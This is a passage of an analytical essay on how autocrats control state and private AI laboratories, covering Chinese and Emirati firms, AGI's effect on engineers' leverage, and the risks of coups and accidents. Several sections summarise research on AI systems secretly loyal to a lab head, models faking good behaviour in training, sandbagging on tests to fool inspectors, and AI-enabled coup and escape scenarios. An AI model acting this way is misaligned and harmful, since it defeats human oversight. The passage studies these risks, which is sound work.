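The reports of these delays come from unnamed people, and a company might exaggerate delays to win help from its own government. Still, the reports suggest that a foreign supplier can slow down a Chinese laboratory considerably. This leverage doesn't protect anyone from the ruler. The US government wants Chinese AI to develop more slowly and isn't offering Moonshot chips in exchange for refusing to work for the police. It would presumably want the slowdown even if China treated its own citizens well.

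Foreigners also lose leverage as they use it. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and one Chinese analyst in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expects the US rule to speed up the move to domestic chips. A laboratory that completes the move will depend on suppliers the ruler can also direct.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the president's brother, gained American investment and advanced chips after the ruler accepted American terms. It had worked closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and had invested in several. American officials worried that technology they allowed it to buy would end up in China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and by February 2024 it had sold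 its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion that April and took a seat on the board, under an agreement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or their equivalent.

Manus lost a foreign owner because its home government objected, while G42 dropped foreign partners under American pressure. That pressure worked partly because it also fell on the ruling family. This is good evidence that outside leverage can change an autocracy's behaviour. But Washington asked the Emirates to keep American technology away from China, a demand that did not affect the family's power at home. The family gained access to better chips, and G42 did not visibly become more able to refuse the family's orders.

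### Whether foreign suspicion pushes firms towards the state

Foreign governments have to decide how to treat companies that are private but captured. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022), in *China's Political Economy and International Backlash*, use the idea of a security dilemma to describe what can go wrong. In the classic version, one state builds up its army because it feels unsafe. Its neighbours can't tell whether it plans to attack, so they arm themselves too, and the first state ends up less safe than before.

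They think the same thing has happened with companies. As the Communist Party tightened its hold on private firms to protect itself, foreign governments could no longer tell private firms apart from the party. US Senator John Cornyn said in 2018 that private and state-owned Chinese firms posed the same risks to American partners. The United States, Europe and others responded by reviewing Chinese investments more strictly and shutting some firms out of their markets.

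Foreign actions also frighten the party. After Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence had broken into Huawei's servers, Beijing set up an internet security body and passed laws tightening its control of networks. Something similar may have happened with AI in 2026. Two of the sources on the July talks said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China. The officials were discussing at the time whether to keep China's best models at home.

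If this is right, treating a private firm as an arm of the state can help make it one. Cheng and Lim thought Beijing kept its shareholdings in AI companies small partly to reduce foreign suspicion. That motive disappears if foreigners suspect every Chinese company equally. A founder who can't sell to Americans, borrow from them or rent their chips also has less to lose by moving closer to officials who can find him customers and computers. Manus tried to become foreign enough for American investors and now has Chinese investors. Moonshot is looking for Chinese chips.

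But the argument explains the foreign reaction better than it explains the party's tightening control. By Pearson and colleagues' account, the party had expanded its control out of fear for its stability before most of the foreign restrictions. The Chinese government would have had a reason to keep its AI engineers in the country even if the United States had welcomed them, perhaps a stronger one, because more of them would have left. Foreign suspicion probably speeds up the capture of private firms, but removing it might not reverse the process. The argument also applies mainly to large firms in strategic industries, and the backlash comes mostly from rich countries. A small Chinese software company may keep its customers in Kenya for years without either government taking an interest.

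Critics of engagement with captured firms reply that it strengthens the autocrat. The facial-recognition company SenseTime took money from American investors, including Qualcomm, before the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. Those investors helped pay for technology that the police could buy. G42's new chips raise the same worry. On this view, a foreign tie makes the company more capable before it restrains the ruler, if it ever does, and he can cut the tie once he has benefited.

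The argument that foreign ties serve the ruler is strong for chips and capital, because they add to what a laboratory can do and the ruler can direct the laboratory. It is much weaker for people. An engineer's chance of a job in London doesn't help the ruler unless she brings her experience home, and it gives her a way to refuse him. A foreign government could deny Moonshot computing power but still give its researchers visas, so that it doesn't treat everyone at the company as an agent of the state.

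Beijing has already made that difficult for senior staff, but students are harder to stop because nobody knows yet which of them will become important. A Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with work accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that leading Chinese researchers who went abroad for postgraduate study went mainly to America, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. Many of those who go to Singapore stay to work there, according to Hindustan Times. Most of the new controls cannot reach them there, but may still reach any parents or siblings in China.

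## How AGI would change a firm's bargaining power

Beijing restricts its AI engineers' travel because it can't easily replace them. Officials could seize a laboratory's offices, computers and shares, but these would be much less useful if the people who train the models left or stopped trying. Much of an owner's leverage over the ruler therefore comes from the firm's staff. Scarce engineers also have leverage over their employers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) points out that Silicon Valley companies give their engineers free gourmet meals and do their laundry so that competitors don't hire them away. AGI that could do these engineers' work would weaken their position with both employers and rulers.

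### Copying a workforce

Building AGI could weaken a firm's bargaining power, because a trained model is easier for the state to copy than a skilled team. A ruler who wants a second team has to find the people and wait while they learn to work together. A model is a file, and even the largest Chinese ones would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, so officials could take a copy and leave the original running. The laboratory would then resemble Yukos, whose oil stayed in the ground no matter who owned the company, more than Yandex, which needed its engineers.

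Copying would also help the ruler keep a loyal workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems of very fast AI progress, suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies. Human staff and their successors may change their minds about the ruler.

An owner could threaten to delete the AGI's weights if officials tried to seize them, but a ruler who foresaw this would demand a copy in advance. An engineer could also smuggle the weights abroad, but the ruler would still have his copy.

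### When a takeover starts to pay

In the earlier example, a takeover would have given the ruler extra control worth 25, but he would have lost 30 from staff leaving and 20 from frightened investors, so he left the laboratory private. Suppose AI can now do nine-tenths of the work of the engineers who would leave. The staff loss falls from 30 to 3, while the value of control and the loss from investors stay the same. The total loss is now 23, less than the 25 he would gain, so a takeover becomes worthwhile.

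If AI could do only half of that work, the staff loss would be 15 and the total 35, and the ruler would still leave the laboratory alone. He would gain from a takeover only if the staff loss fell below 5. Automation could therefore go on for years without visibly changing how he treats the laboratory, until one new model brought the loss below that threshold.

AGI would probably make control of the laboratory far more valuable, which also favours a takeover. But investors would have more to lose, and a ruler who still needed their money might hesitate to seize it.

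An AI laboratory might well weaken its own bargaining position by automating its employees' jobs. Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff, then lay them off, and then automate the jobs above them. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for US$10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A company that refused to use it would lose to competitors that used it. At an AI laboratory, each step would save the owner money and make the company easier for the ruler to take over. Competition between laboratories gives engineers other places to work, but it would also push every laboratory to automate engineers' jobs.

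Drago and Laine think one or two more leaps in AI performance could make technology companies largely automatable. They acknowledge that regulation, unions, cost and sceptical managers could slow automation, and that AI may take longer to learn work that requires long-term planning or is hard to judge objectively.

### AI as a cheap inspector

AI might also make a takeover unnecessary by making disobedience easier to detect. A firm disobeys an order when its gain exceeds the expected penalty. In the earlier example, the firm gained 10 from disobeying and faced a 20% chance of a penalty of 40, so the expected penalty was 8. If AI inspectors read every message, code change and training record, and this raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty would rise to 20 and the firm would obey.

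Once the firm obeys, the ruler has less to gain by running it himself. If the extra control is now worth only 10 to him and a takeover would lose him 23, he is better off leaving the firm in private hands, even though he could replace the staff. The laboratory keeps its owner and shareholders but can no longer disobey quietly, and its ownership would not reveal this loss of independence.

Chinese officials already use AI to watch citizens. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, reports that state bodies used to collect more video and text than they could analyse, and that AI now processes it in real time. Analysing a company's internal records would be a much smaller job.

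Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can watch a population so well in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). Any system that predicts who is dangerous will miss some threats and flag some innocent people, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If officials investigate everyone flagged, they waste time and make enemies, but if they ignore the alerts, the system is useless.

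This objection is much weaker for a laboratory. If ten of its 1,000 employees were disobeying orders, an equally accurate system would flag about ten guilty people and ten innocent ones, and officials could question all twenty. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI works better in controlled settings, where the state already knows whom it suspects.

Their other objections apply to laboratories too. People learn what a system detects and avoid it, so engineers might disguise careless work as honest failure. The officials who run the system also have their own interests. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. An official who runs an AI inspector could hide a laboratory's failures from the ruler, or invent some to get rid of a rival.

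The state may also have to use the industry's own models to inspect AI laboratories. A laboratory with the country's best model could probably hide things from an inspector that relied on a weaker one. The ruler could use one laboratory's model to check another's, which gives him a reason to keep several laboratories.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would weaken the position of everyone a ruler depends on, including his engineers. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has often restrained rulers. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all of this work, a strike would achieve little, because he could replace the strikers. After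 taking power he could replace his own allies too.

If they are right, a government would have much less reason to tolerate its opponents. Dahl argued that governments do so when suppression would hurt them more than toleration, but the ruler would then lose little by punishing any group, whether laboratory owners or train drivers.

The argument makes strong assumptions:

- AI surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development and strategic planning.
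- It can also do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and labourers.
- For a ruler to do without people, governments and armies have to deploy these systems widely.

Forethought does not assume that the country is a democracy or an autocracy, that only one laboratory leads, or that developers succeed in making AI do what they want.

If AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, it would not meet the second assumption. A ruler who had it could replace the engineers at a laboratory and still need people to guard the building. He might not need them for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost US$18 an hour to run and could cost less than US$1 once companies mass-produced them, though matching people at every task would take significant technical progress. He also wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded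 with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening, so a fairly small number of loyal machines might be enough to deter a mutiny.

A ruler who relied on such machines would also have to trust whoever built them. Forethought warns that the head of a laboratory could secretly make its AI systems loyal to himself, and that those systems could pass that loyalty to the next generation. This could give the owner more power over the ruler than his engineers ever did. But he could use it only once, and like Prigozhin's power, it could replace the ruler but not limit what a ruler can do. A ruler who suspected such a plan would have a strong reason to take over the laboratory before it supplied his army.

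### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion from economics. They think states and companies care about ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. A state that lives on oil needs their work less, and countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which states and companies that earn their money from AI stop investing in people. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out.

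They assume that AI and robots will eventually do almost all work more cheaply than people, that a few organisations will control that AI and those robots, and that governments will mostly follow their economic incentives. They accept that culture and institutions can resist those incentives. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it has shared the wealth widely.

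Their evidence on autocracies is more complicated. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than US$8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who ruled them throughout that period came to power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that credible threats of revolt led some rulers, including Oman's, to build welfare states.

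If that explanation is right, an autocrat who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them if he fears them. So the intelligence curse in an autocracy depends mostly on whether AI removes that fear. Drago and Laine expect it to, because the state could spot nearly every serious threat and use cheap drones against an uprising. They conclude that autocracies with such AI will suffer the curse and that escaping it probably requires democracy. This seems plausible if the drones work as well as Drago and Laine expect, but their economic argument then relies heavily on their military one.

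The curse's effect on the company that owns the AI is less clear. If AGI did most of the work, the Chinese government would depend much less on most private firms and much more on a few laboratories. Drago and Laine expect AI laboratories to gain economic power that only states have had before. In an autocracy, though, a company that earned such a large share of the country's income would be an obvious target for seizure, as Yukos was. A ruler who took over an AGI laboratory would gain a much larger source of patronage than the state companies that Mexico's PRI sold off.

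### Chips, electricity and unwritten knowledge

A ruler who seizes the weights still needs chips and electricity to run the model, and a great many chips if he wants it to replace a large workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one can easily concentrate this power. That would give foreign governments leverage over the ruler, but the engineers he had replaced wouldn't regain theirs. The foreign governments' leverage would also weaken as his own chip industry improved.

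Tacit knowledge, know-how that people have never written down, is more useful to the engineers. Drago discusses it as a barrier to automation in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). An experienced researcher may remember which training methods failed and sense that a run is going wrong before the measurements show it. The ruler could do without her if he only wanted to run the model he had seized, but he would probably need her to build the next one, which would matter a great deal to him in a race with the United States.

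But this protection may weaken as researchers do more of their work through AI systems. Those systems can record the researchers' instructions, corrections and failed attempts, and a later model could learn from the records. A laboratory would want the records for its own use, and officials could take them along with the weights.

### When the ruler's information is bad

Some political scientists think AI could weaken autocrats by misleading them. According to MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that officials will falsify the numbers their careers depend on, and AI trained on those numbers will produce false conclusions.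 An autocracy also has fewer critics who can point out the mistakes.

Farrell describes a test in which Eddie Yang used a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of ten million Weibo posts. Censors want AI that can recognise dangerous posts in a crisis, when people say things they normally wouldn't. But people who fear punishment don't write such posts, so the AI has few examples to train on. In Yang's simulations, adding more censored data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese government couldn't censor them, improved accuracy significantly.

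This is good evidence about the censorship systems Yang tested, but it may not apply to AGI. Developers train language models on text from much of the world, and Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that the original avoided. A ruler could keep an uncensored version for himself, though his officials might be reluctant to give him one that contradicted him.

The argument also has limited bearing on the laboratory. An AI system that misjudges public opinion may still write excellent code, so a misled ruler could replace his engineers with it. He could also decide too early that he no longer needed them, take over the laboratory and ruin it. China's leaders apparently overestimated their lead in AI in 2021, and a laboratory that exaggerates its progress to please them would encourage the same mistake.

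*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* formally models how dictators come to make such mistakes. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. He would not have to make that choice with an AI adviser that was both loyal and competent, but he would be as badly informed as before if the adviser had learned to agree with him.

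### Machines the ruler can't punish

A ruler who replaced his engineers with AI systems might not be able to control those either. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it can move across borders and the state can't deter it with prison or threats. It can imitate loyalty to the nation or the party, but the state can't rely on this as it might rely on a person's loyalty. Veitch adds that AI will leave the regime with more unemployed and unhappy citizens to manage.

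A state may be able to control an AI system that it can't punish. The owner of the computers running the system can switch it off or retrain it without having to frighten it. An advanced AI system also needs a lot of computing power wherever it goes, which limits where it can hide. But these controls work only if somebody notices the problem in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an AI system might fake good behaviour during training and reveal its real aims only after it had made many copies of itself.

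An AI system that escaped the ruler's control wouldn't be protecting anyone from him. But the risk of an escape could give the laboratory's staff some leverage if they were the only people who could prevent it. The ruler would then need their expertise even after AI could do the rest of their work, though he might dismiss them at that point if he didn't understand the risk.

### Before and after the staff are dispensable

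Outsiders cannot easily tell how replaceable a laboratory's researchers already are. American developers have said publicly that AI writes much of their code, but they are reporting on themselves, and writing code is only part of the work. Coding tests give some idea of how fast that part has changed. According to Drago and Laine, the best models solved 4.4% of a set of real-world programming problems in 2023 and 49% by the beginning of 2025, and the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months.

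These figures suggest that AI can take over a growing share of the routine work at a leading laboratory. They aren't evidence that it can replace the people who choose the research questions and judge the answers, and the laboratory may depend on those people most. So a ruler can't assume that automating half of the coding would halve the damage from losing the staff. A laboratory with weaker models probably needs its engineers more. But the figures are from early 2025, and AI can probably do more of the work now.

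Senior researchers may have more leverage than ever until their work is automated, because the ruler badly wants AGI and only a few people can build it. But there may be so few of them that he can watch each one, pay them generously and confiscate their passports. Once their work is automated, they could still refuse to work for him, but that would do him little harm.

Engineers at an AI laboratory would find it hard to bargain over the future. A ruler could promise to leave the laboratory independent if it built AGI for him, but once it had, he would no longer need the staff and would have little reason to keep his word. The engineers' best chance of a lasting effect is to use their leverage early to do things he can't reverse, such as publishing model weights or settling abroad with their families. They may not know how long they have before he can do without them. The ruler may not know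 either, so his leaving a laboratory alone so far is little evidence of what he will do when he can run it without them.

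## The risks of a state laboratory and a captured private one compared

A ruler's choice between one state laboratory, one captured private laboratory and several captured private ones could affect five risks, even if all three options delivered equally capable AI at the same time. The ruler might become entrenched, an insider might use the AI to overthrow him, the AI might cause an accident or escape control, the country might use it against other countries, and the outside world might not find out what it can do.

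### Entrenchment of the ruler

A ruler is entrenched once no group inside the country can remove him. AGI could entrench him by doing the work of the soldiers and officials he now needs, and a laboratory might prevent or delay this by refusing to help. A private founder is slightly better placed to refuse than the director of a state laboratory. The ruler can dismiss a director quickly but would need longer to remove a founder who owns two-thirds of the shares. The founder may also have foreign customers who would prefer not to buy from a company that supplies the secret police.

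The difference in risk is probably small, though. A private laboratory has to hand over the AGI only once, because officials can then copy it. A founder who held out for six months would achieve little against a ruler who might stay in power for forty years. Weibo's managers disobeyed about a sixth of the orders they received, but most of those orders concerned only a few posts, and an order to hand over model weights is much easier to enforce.

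Private ownership could also make entrenchment more likely by bringing AGI sooner. Chinese facial-recognition companies wrote more software after the police hired them, and the loyalists rulers appoint to run state bodies may be less competent than a founder. If a state laboratory took five years longer to build AGI, people would have five more years to remove the ruler, and that delay would matter far more than a founder's reluctance.

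Having several laboratories makes refusal less likely to stop a ruler, who needs only one to comply. Suppose there are five, and each has an even chance of refusing to build a system for tracking dissidents. If they decide independently, all five will refuse about 3% of the time, whereas a single laboratory would refuse half the time. In practice founders would influence one another, so the figure for five would be higher than 3%, but it couldn't exceed 50%. Engineers might be more willing to refuse if they could move to a competitor, which would offset this a little.

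All of this rests on indirect evidence, because none of the studies of Chinese companies compares them with a state laboratory doing the same work.

### Whether a founder or a security chief could seize power

An insider could use AI systems secretly loyal to him against the government he works for. Forethought also warns about exclusive access, where a few people have AI much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This can be dangerous even if the army uses no AI.

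Hiding a loyalty in a leading model would be hard today, because the training takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. It would become much easier once AI systems did most of the development, because the head of a laboratory could have them do this work too. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI was weaker than the laboratory's or if the laboratory didn't let them see its training data.

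A company founder is well placed to make AI models secretly loyal to him. He decides who trains the models, and he can demand unrestricted access to them by arguing that it makes him more productive. But he has no soldiers, so he would have to wait until the army had installed his systems.

A security chief already commands armed men. He probably couldn't alter a model himself, but he could cite national security to demand access to it and keep other people out. Exclusive access may therefore be more useful to him than a model's secret loyalty. He could ask the AI which generals were unhappy, what each of them wanted and how to approach them without alerting the ruler.

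Neither man would need to control most of the army. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why a minority can succeed. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to convince everyone that they have already won, and officers who dislike them keep quiet because they think the others have accepted the coup. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

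The director of a laboratory can still threaten the ruler when the state owns it. In Forethought's fictional example, Nathan Reeves, the appointed director of an American government project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He has them make the army's drones and tanks secretly loyal to him, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, he has robots surround the White House. An autocrat could try to prevent this by replacing the director of a state laboratory every two years, which he couldn't easily do with the founder of a private one. But a new director might not be able to detect what the previous one had done to the models.

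It is hard to say whether the ruler would watch the founder or the security chief more closely. More people probably watch the founder. Officials can restrict his travel, a party cell can report on him, and regulators can inspect his company. The security chief runs much of this surveillance himself, so the ruler has to watch him through rival agencies and bodyguards. Rulers have good reason to watch their security chiefs. In 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee, and in 1991 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead a failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. These cases show that security chiefs can be dangerous, but they don't show how closely rulers usually watch them.

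Ordinary surveillance also works better against a security chief than against a founder. A tapped phone may reveal that a security chief has been meeting generals, but it won't reveal that a founder has changed some training data, which he may have mentioned only to his AI systems. A ruler could track the founder's movements all day and still not discover the plot.

A captured private laboratory has one possible advantage over a state one. The founder controls the training while the security service inspects it, so a plotter on either side has to deceive the other or bring it into the plot. If the security ministry owned the laboratory, one man might control both the training and the inspection. But this protection comes from separating the people who build the AI from those who check it, so the ruler could also get it by putting a state laboratory under the science ministry and letting the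 security service inspect it.

Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher when a single project leads the field. If there are several leading projects, nobody has exclusive access to the most capable AI, and each project has AI good enough to look for hidden loyalties in the others' models. Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from more than one supplier. This recommendation was written for democracies, but it would appeal to any ruler who worried about his own safety.

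More laboratories also mean more people who could attempt a coup. Suppose a sole founder has a 2% chance of trying and would succeed half the time, so the risk of a successful coup is 1%. With five founders, each as likely to try, the ruler should expect about five times as many attempts. He is safer only if each attempt now has less than a 10% chance of success. That seems plausible if the laboratories really inspect one another's models, but much less so if the army only divides its orders equally among them. Each founder would then supply a fifth of the army's systems, twice the share that Davidson thinks could be enough, and the rest might not intervene.

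The harm from such a coup would depend on whom it removed. Davidson points out that most past coups took place in countries that were already badly governed, so they did less harm than they would have done in a healthy democracy. An autocrat's subjects might be no worse off under a founder or a security chief than under him. But a new ruler with AGI might be much harder to remove than the old one. Anything that protects the present ruler from insiders, such as having several suppliers, also helps to entrench him.

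Almost all of this comparison is based on reasoning rather than evidence. Researchers have built AI systems that hide their aims until a particular moment, so secret loyalties are not merely speculative, but nobody has used such a system to take over a government.

### Accidents and loss of control

State programmes can be in a hurry too, just as people often worry that private laboratories will be careless because they want to beat their competitors. On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, recalled in a memoir excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development* that the fire killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, and dozens of others. Weapons and Warfare describes Nedelin as an impatient artilleryman who knew little about rockets. The missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, ran one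 of the state design bureaus that developed weapons, and his main rival was Sergei Korolev.

No shareholder was pressing for a launch that day. The government then announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, so other engineers couldn't openly discuss what had gone wrong.

This is only one accident, but it shows how rivalry and official secrecy can make a state programme dangerous. An AGI laboratory would face similar pressures whoever owned it. A state director might skip a test to meet the ruler's deadline, and a founder might skip it to release a product before a competitor. As a private laboratory came closer to AGI, the ruler would probably become its most important customer, and the founder's reasons for rushing would become more like the state director's.

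Fear of reporting bad news may be somewhat worse in a state laboratory, where a director's whole career depends on his superiors. A founder also has reasons to hide problems, since he could lose his company. But a private laboratory that sells to the public hears from its users, including foreigners whom officials can't silence. If a model behaves strangely, thousands of users may notice and complain, while a secret state laboratory has to find the same faults by itself.

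This advantage applies only to models that the public can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examine internal deployment, in which a developer gives only its own staff and systems access to a model. They expect developers to use their most advanced models internally first, especially to automate AI research. One danger is that a model secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend could use this work to gain more computing power and influence over its successors without anyone noticing. Stix and colleagues write about companies, but they add that many of these concerns would remain if companies merged with government projects or came under partial state control.

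China's security assessments for chatbots cover services for the public, so they may do little to detect problems in models used only inside a laboratory. Officials could demand to inspect those models too, and a state laboratory would find it harder to refuse than a captured private one. What officials learned would depend on how skilled the inspectors were and whether they dared to report what they found.

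Centralisation could make AI harder to steal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government put all AGI development into a single project. It cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing their model weights without government help. A single project would also have fewer buildings to guard and fewer staff to vet. It could pause when something went wrong because no domestic rival would be about to overtake it, although its leaders might still fear a foreign one.

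Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safety features that would make such a project less likely to ignore warnings:

- Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.
- An employee who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous while a representative argued the case, and the project would have to resolve the complaint.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of a new model.
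- An urgent warning would go straight to the top, as in the system the United States set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year that system cut the time a report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An autocrat could copy the warning system, and might well want to, but he couldn't create a board with authority over himself, because no legislature or court could enforce its decisions against him. Anonymous complaints also require a recipient whom employees trust not to give their names to the police. So a centralised project in an autocracy would probably get most of the extra security and few of the extra safeguards. Even for the United States, Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, and warns that a careless project could do more harm than leaving AI to companies.

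It isn't clear whether a single state laboratory would have more accidents than a single private one. Having several laboratories is probably more dangerous than having one, since any of them could cut corners or lose its weights to a spy. They could learn from one another's accidents, but only if they heard about them.

### Use against other countries

A laboratory with customers in Germany has a commercial reason to oppose a cyberattack on Germany. The ruler can ignore this, and he may even find those customers useful. If offices abroad relied on a private company's AI, he could order the company to collect their information or sabotage their work. Foreigners are less likely to install software from a ministry of defence than from a private company, so a captured private laboratory might be more useful to him for spying and sabotage than a state one.

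The best evidence on whether weapons makers push a country towards aggression comes from the Soviet Union, where the state owned all of them. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published and summarised a 1995 study by a Pentagon contractor. The study found that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, including some they didn't want. Design bureaus made several types of missile for the same task, in what the study called an "internal arms race". When some people proposed fewer missiles, industry officials objected that workers would lose their jobs.

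Critics of private arms companies usually blame the profit motive for the companies' pursuit of weapons orders. The Soviet design bureaus had no shareholders and still wanted orders, so state ownership doesn't seem to protect much against an arms build-up.

But making too many weapons didn't make Soviet leaders eager to use them. According to a general who was there, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a nuclear launch button during a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was definitely only an exercise. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) concludes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior party adviser, that the missile programme of the 1970s was mainly meant to let Soviet forces retaliate after an American attack. The planners spent heavily on protecting missiles from nuclear explosions, but abandoned a guided warhead that would have been very useful for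 striking first.

Some of this evidence may be biased, because many of the people interviewed for the 1995 study were military officers, who had a motive to blame the industry for waste. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much influence over the size of the nuclear force. But Podvig, who relies more on documents, also attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the defence industry.

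The case may not tell us much about AGI, because Brezhnev feared retaliation that would have killed tens of millions of people. A ruler who used AGI to hack foreign power stations might hope that nobody could prove he was responsible. He would then have less to fear, whoever had built the AGI. Several laboratories competing for military contracts would probably give him more ways to attack, but there is no good evidence that they would make him more willing to attack.

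### Concealment from the outside world

Outsiders can usually learn more about a private laboratory than a state one, because private laboratories have stronger commercial reasons to publish their work and offer models that anyone can test.

Secrecy can be dangerous even when a country has nothing terrible to hide. In the 1970s American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but had to estimate how good they were. It estimated that improved missiles introduced at the end of the decade would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400 metres, according to the documents Podvig used. American intelligence also overestimated how much blast pressure Soviet silos could withstand, by a factor of at least three.

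These errors fed fears of a Soviet attack on America's missile silos, which helped persuade the United States to build new missiles. In 1981 American intelligence estimated that such an attack could already destroy 75% to 80% of the silos housing Minuteman missiles. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991.

Foreign governments might count a secret AGI project's data centres from satellite photographs and estimate how many chips it had, but still not know how capable its best model was. They might overestimate the model and rush their own AGI or attack the data centres, or underestimate it and give the ruler who controls it a chance to surprise them.

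Private ownership makes a laboratory more open only as long as it sells its best work. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back more of their best work as AI becomes useful for AI research, because a company that keeps its best model can use it to get further ahead. Some models might never be released. Forethought adds that the head of a laboratory could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, so that even inspectors would underestimate it. A private laboratory close to AGI might therefore reveal little more than a state one. In China, a new registration requirement and proposed export controls could make private laboratories less open before then.

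The number of laboratories probably matters more for secrecy than for entrenchment. Refusing to help a ruler entrench himself is useless unless every capable laboratory joins in, but a single laboratory can reveal how advanced the country's AI is. Competition also discourages secrecy, since a company that hides its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Engineers who move between companies know what several of them are doing, and an engineer might talk. A ruler could still order all the laboratories to keep quiet, though he would have more people to watch.

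The evidence that private firms are open is fairly good for today's models, because people outside China can use and test many of them, but it is much weaker for AGI.

### Whether several laboratories matter more than private ones

The table gives a rough judgement on each risk.

| Risk | One private laboratory instead of one state laboratory | Several private laboratories instead of one | Evidence |
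|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Little difference | Little difference, though refusal is less effective | Weak and indirect |
| Seizure of power by insiders | Unclear | Probably safer if laboratories inspect one another's models | Mostly reasoning |
| Accidents and loss of control | Unclear | Probably more dangerous | Weak |
| Use against other countries | Unclear | Probably more weapons, no clear effect on their use | One main historical case, without private firms |
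| Concealment | More open, but less so close to AGI | More open | Fairly good for current models, weak for AGI |

If these judgements are about right, most of the risks depend more on the number of laboratories than on who owns them, though having more isn't always safer. The Soviet design bureaus are a useful check, because there were several and none was private.

The Soviet design bureaus competed hard. In the spring of 1960 Vladimir Chelomei, who ran one of them, presented his space plans to Khrushchev, then to the deputy defence minister, and the following day to the minister, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Rival designs often went into production at the same time. According to Time's *The Soviets*, the country had six types of interceptor jet, while its people had little choice of shoes or overcoats.

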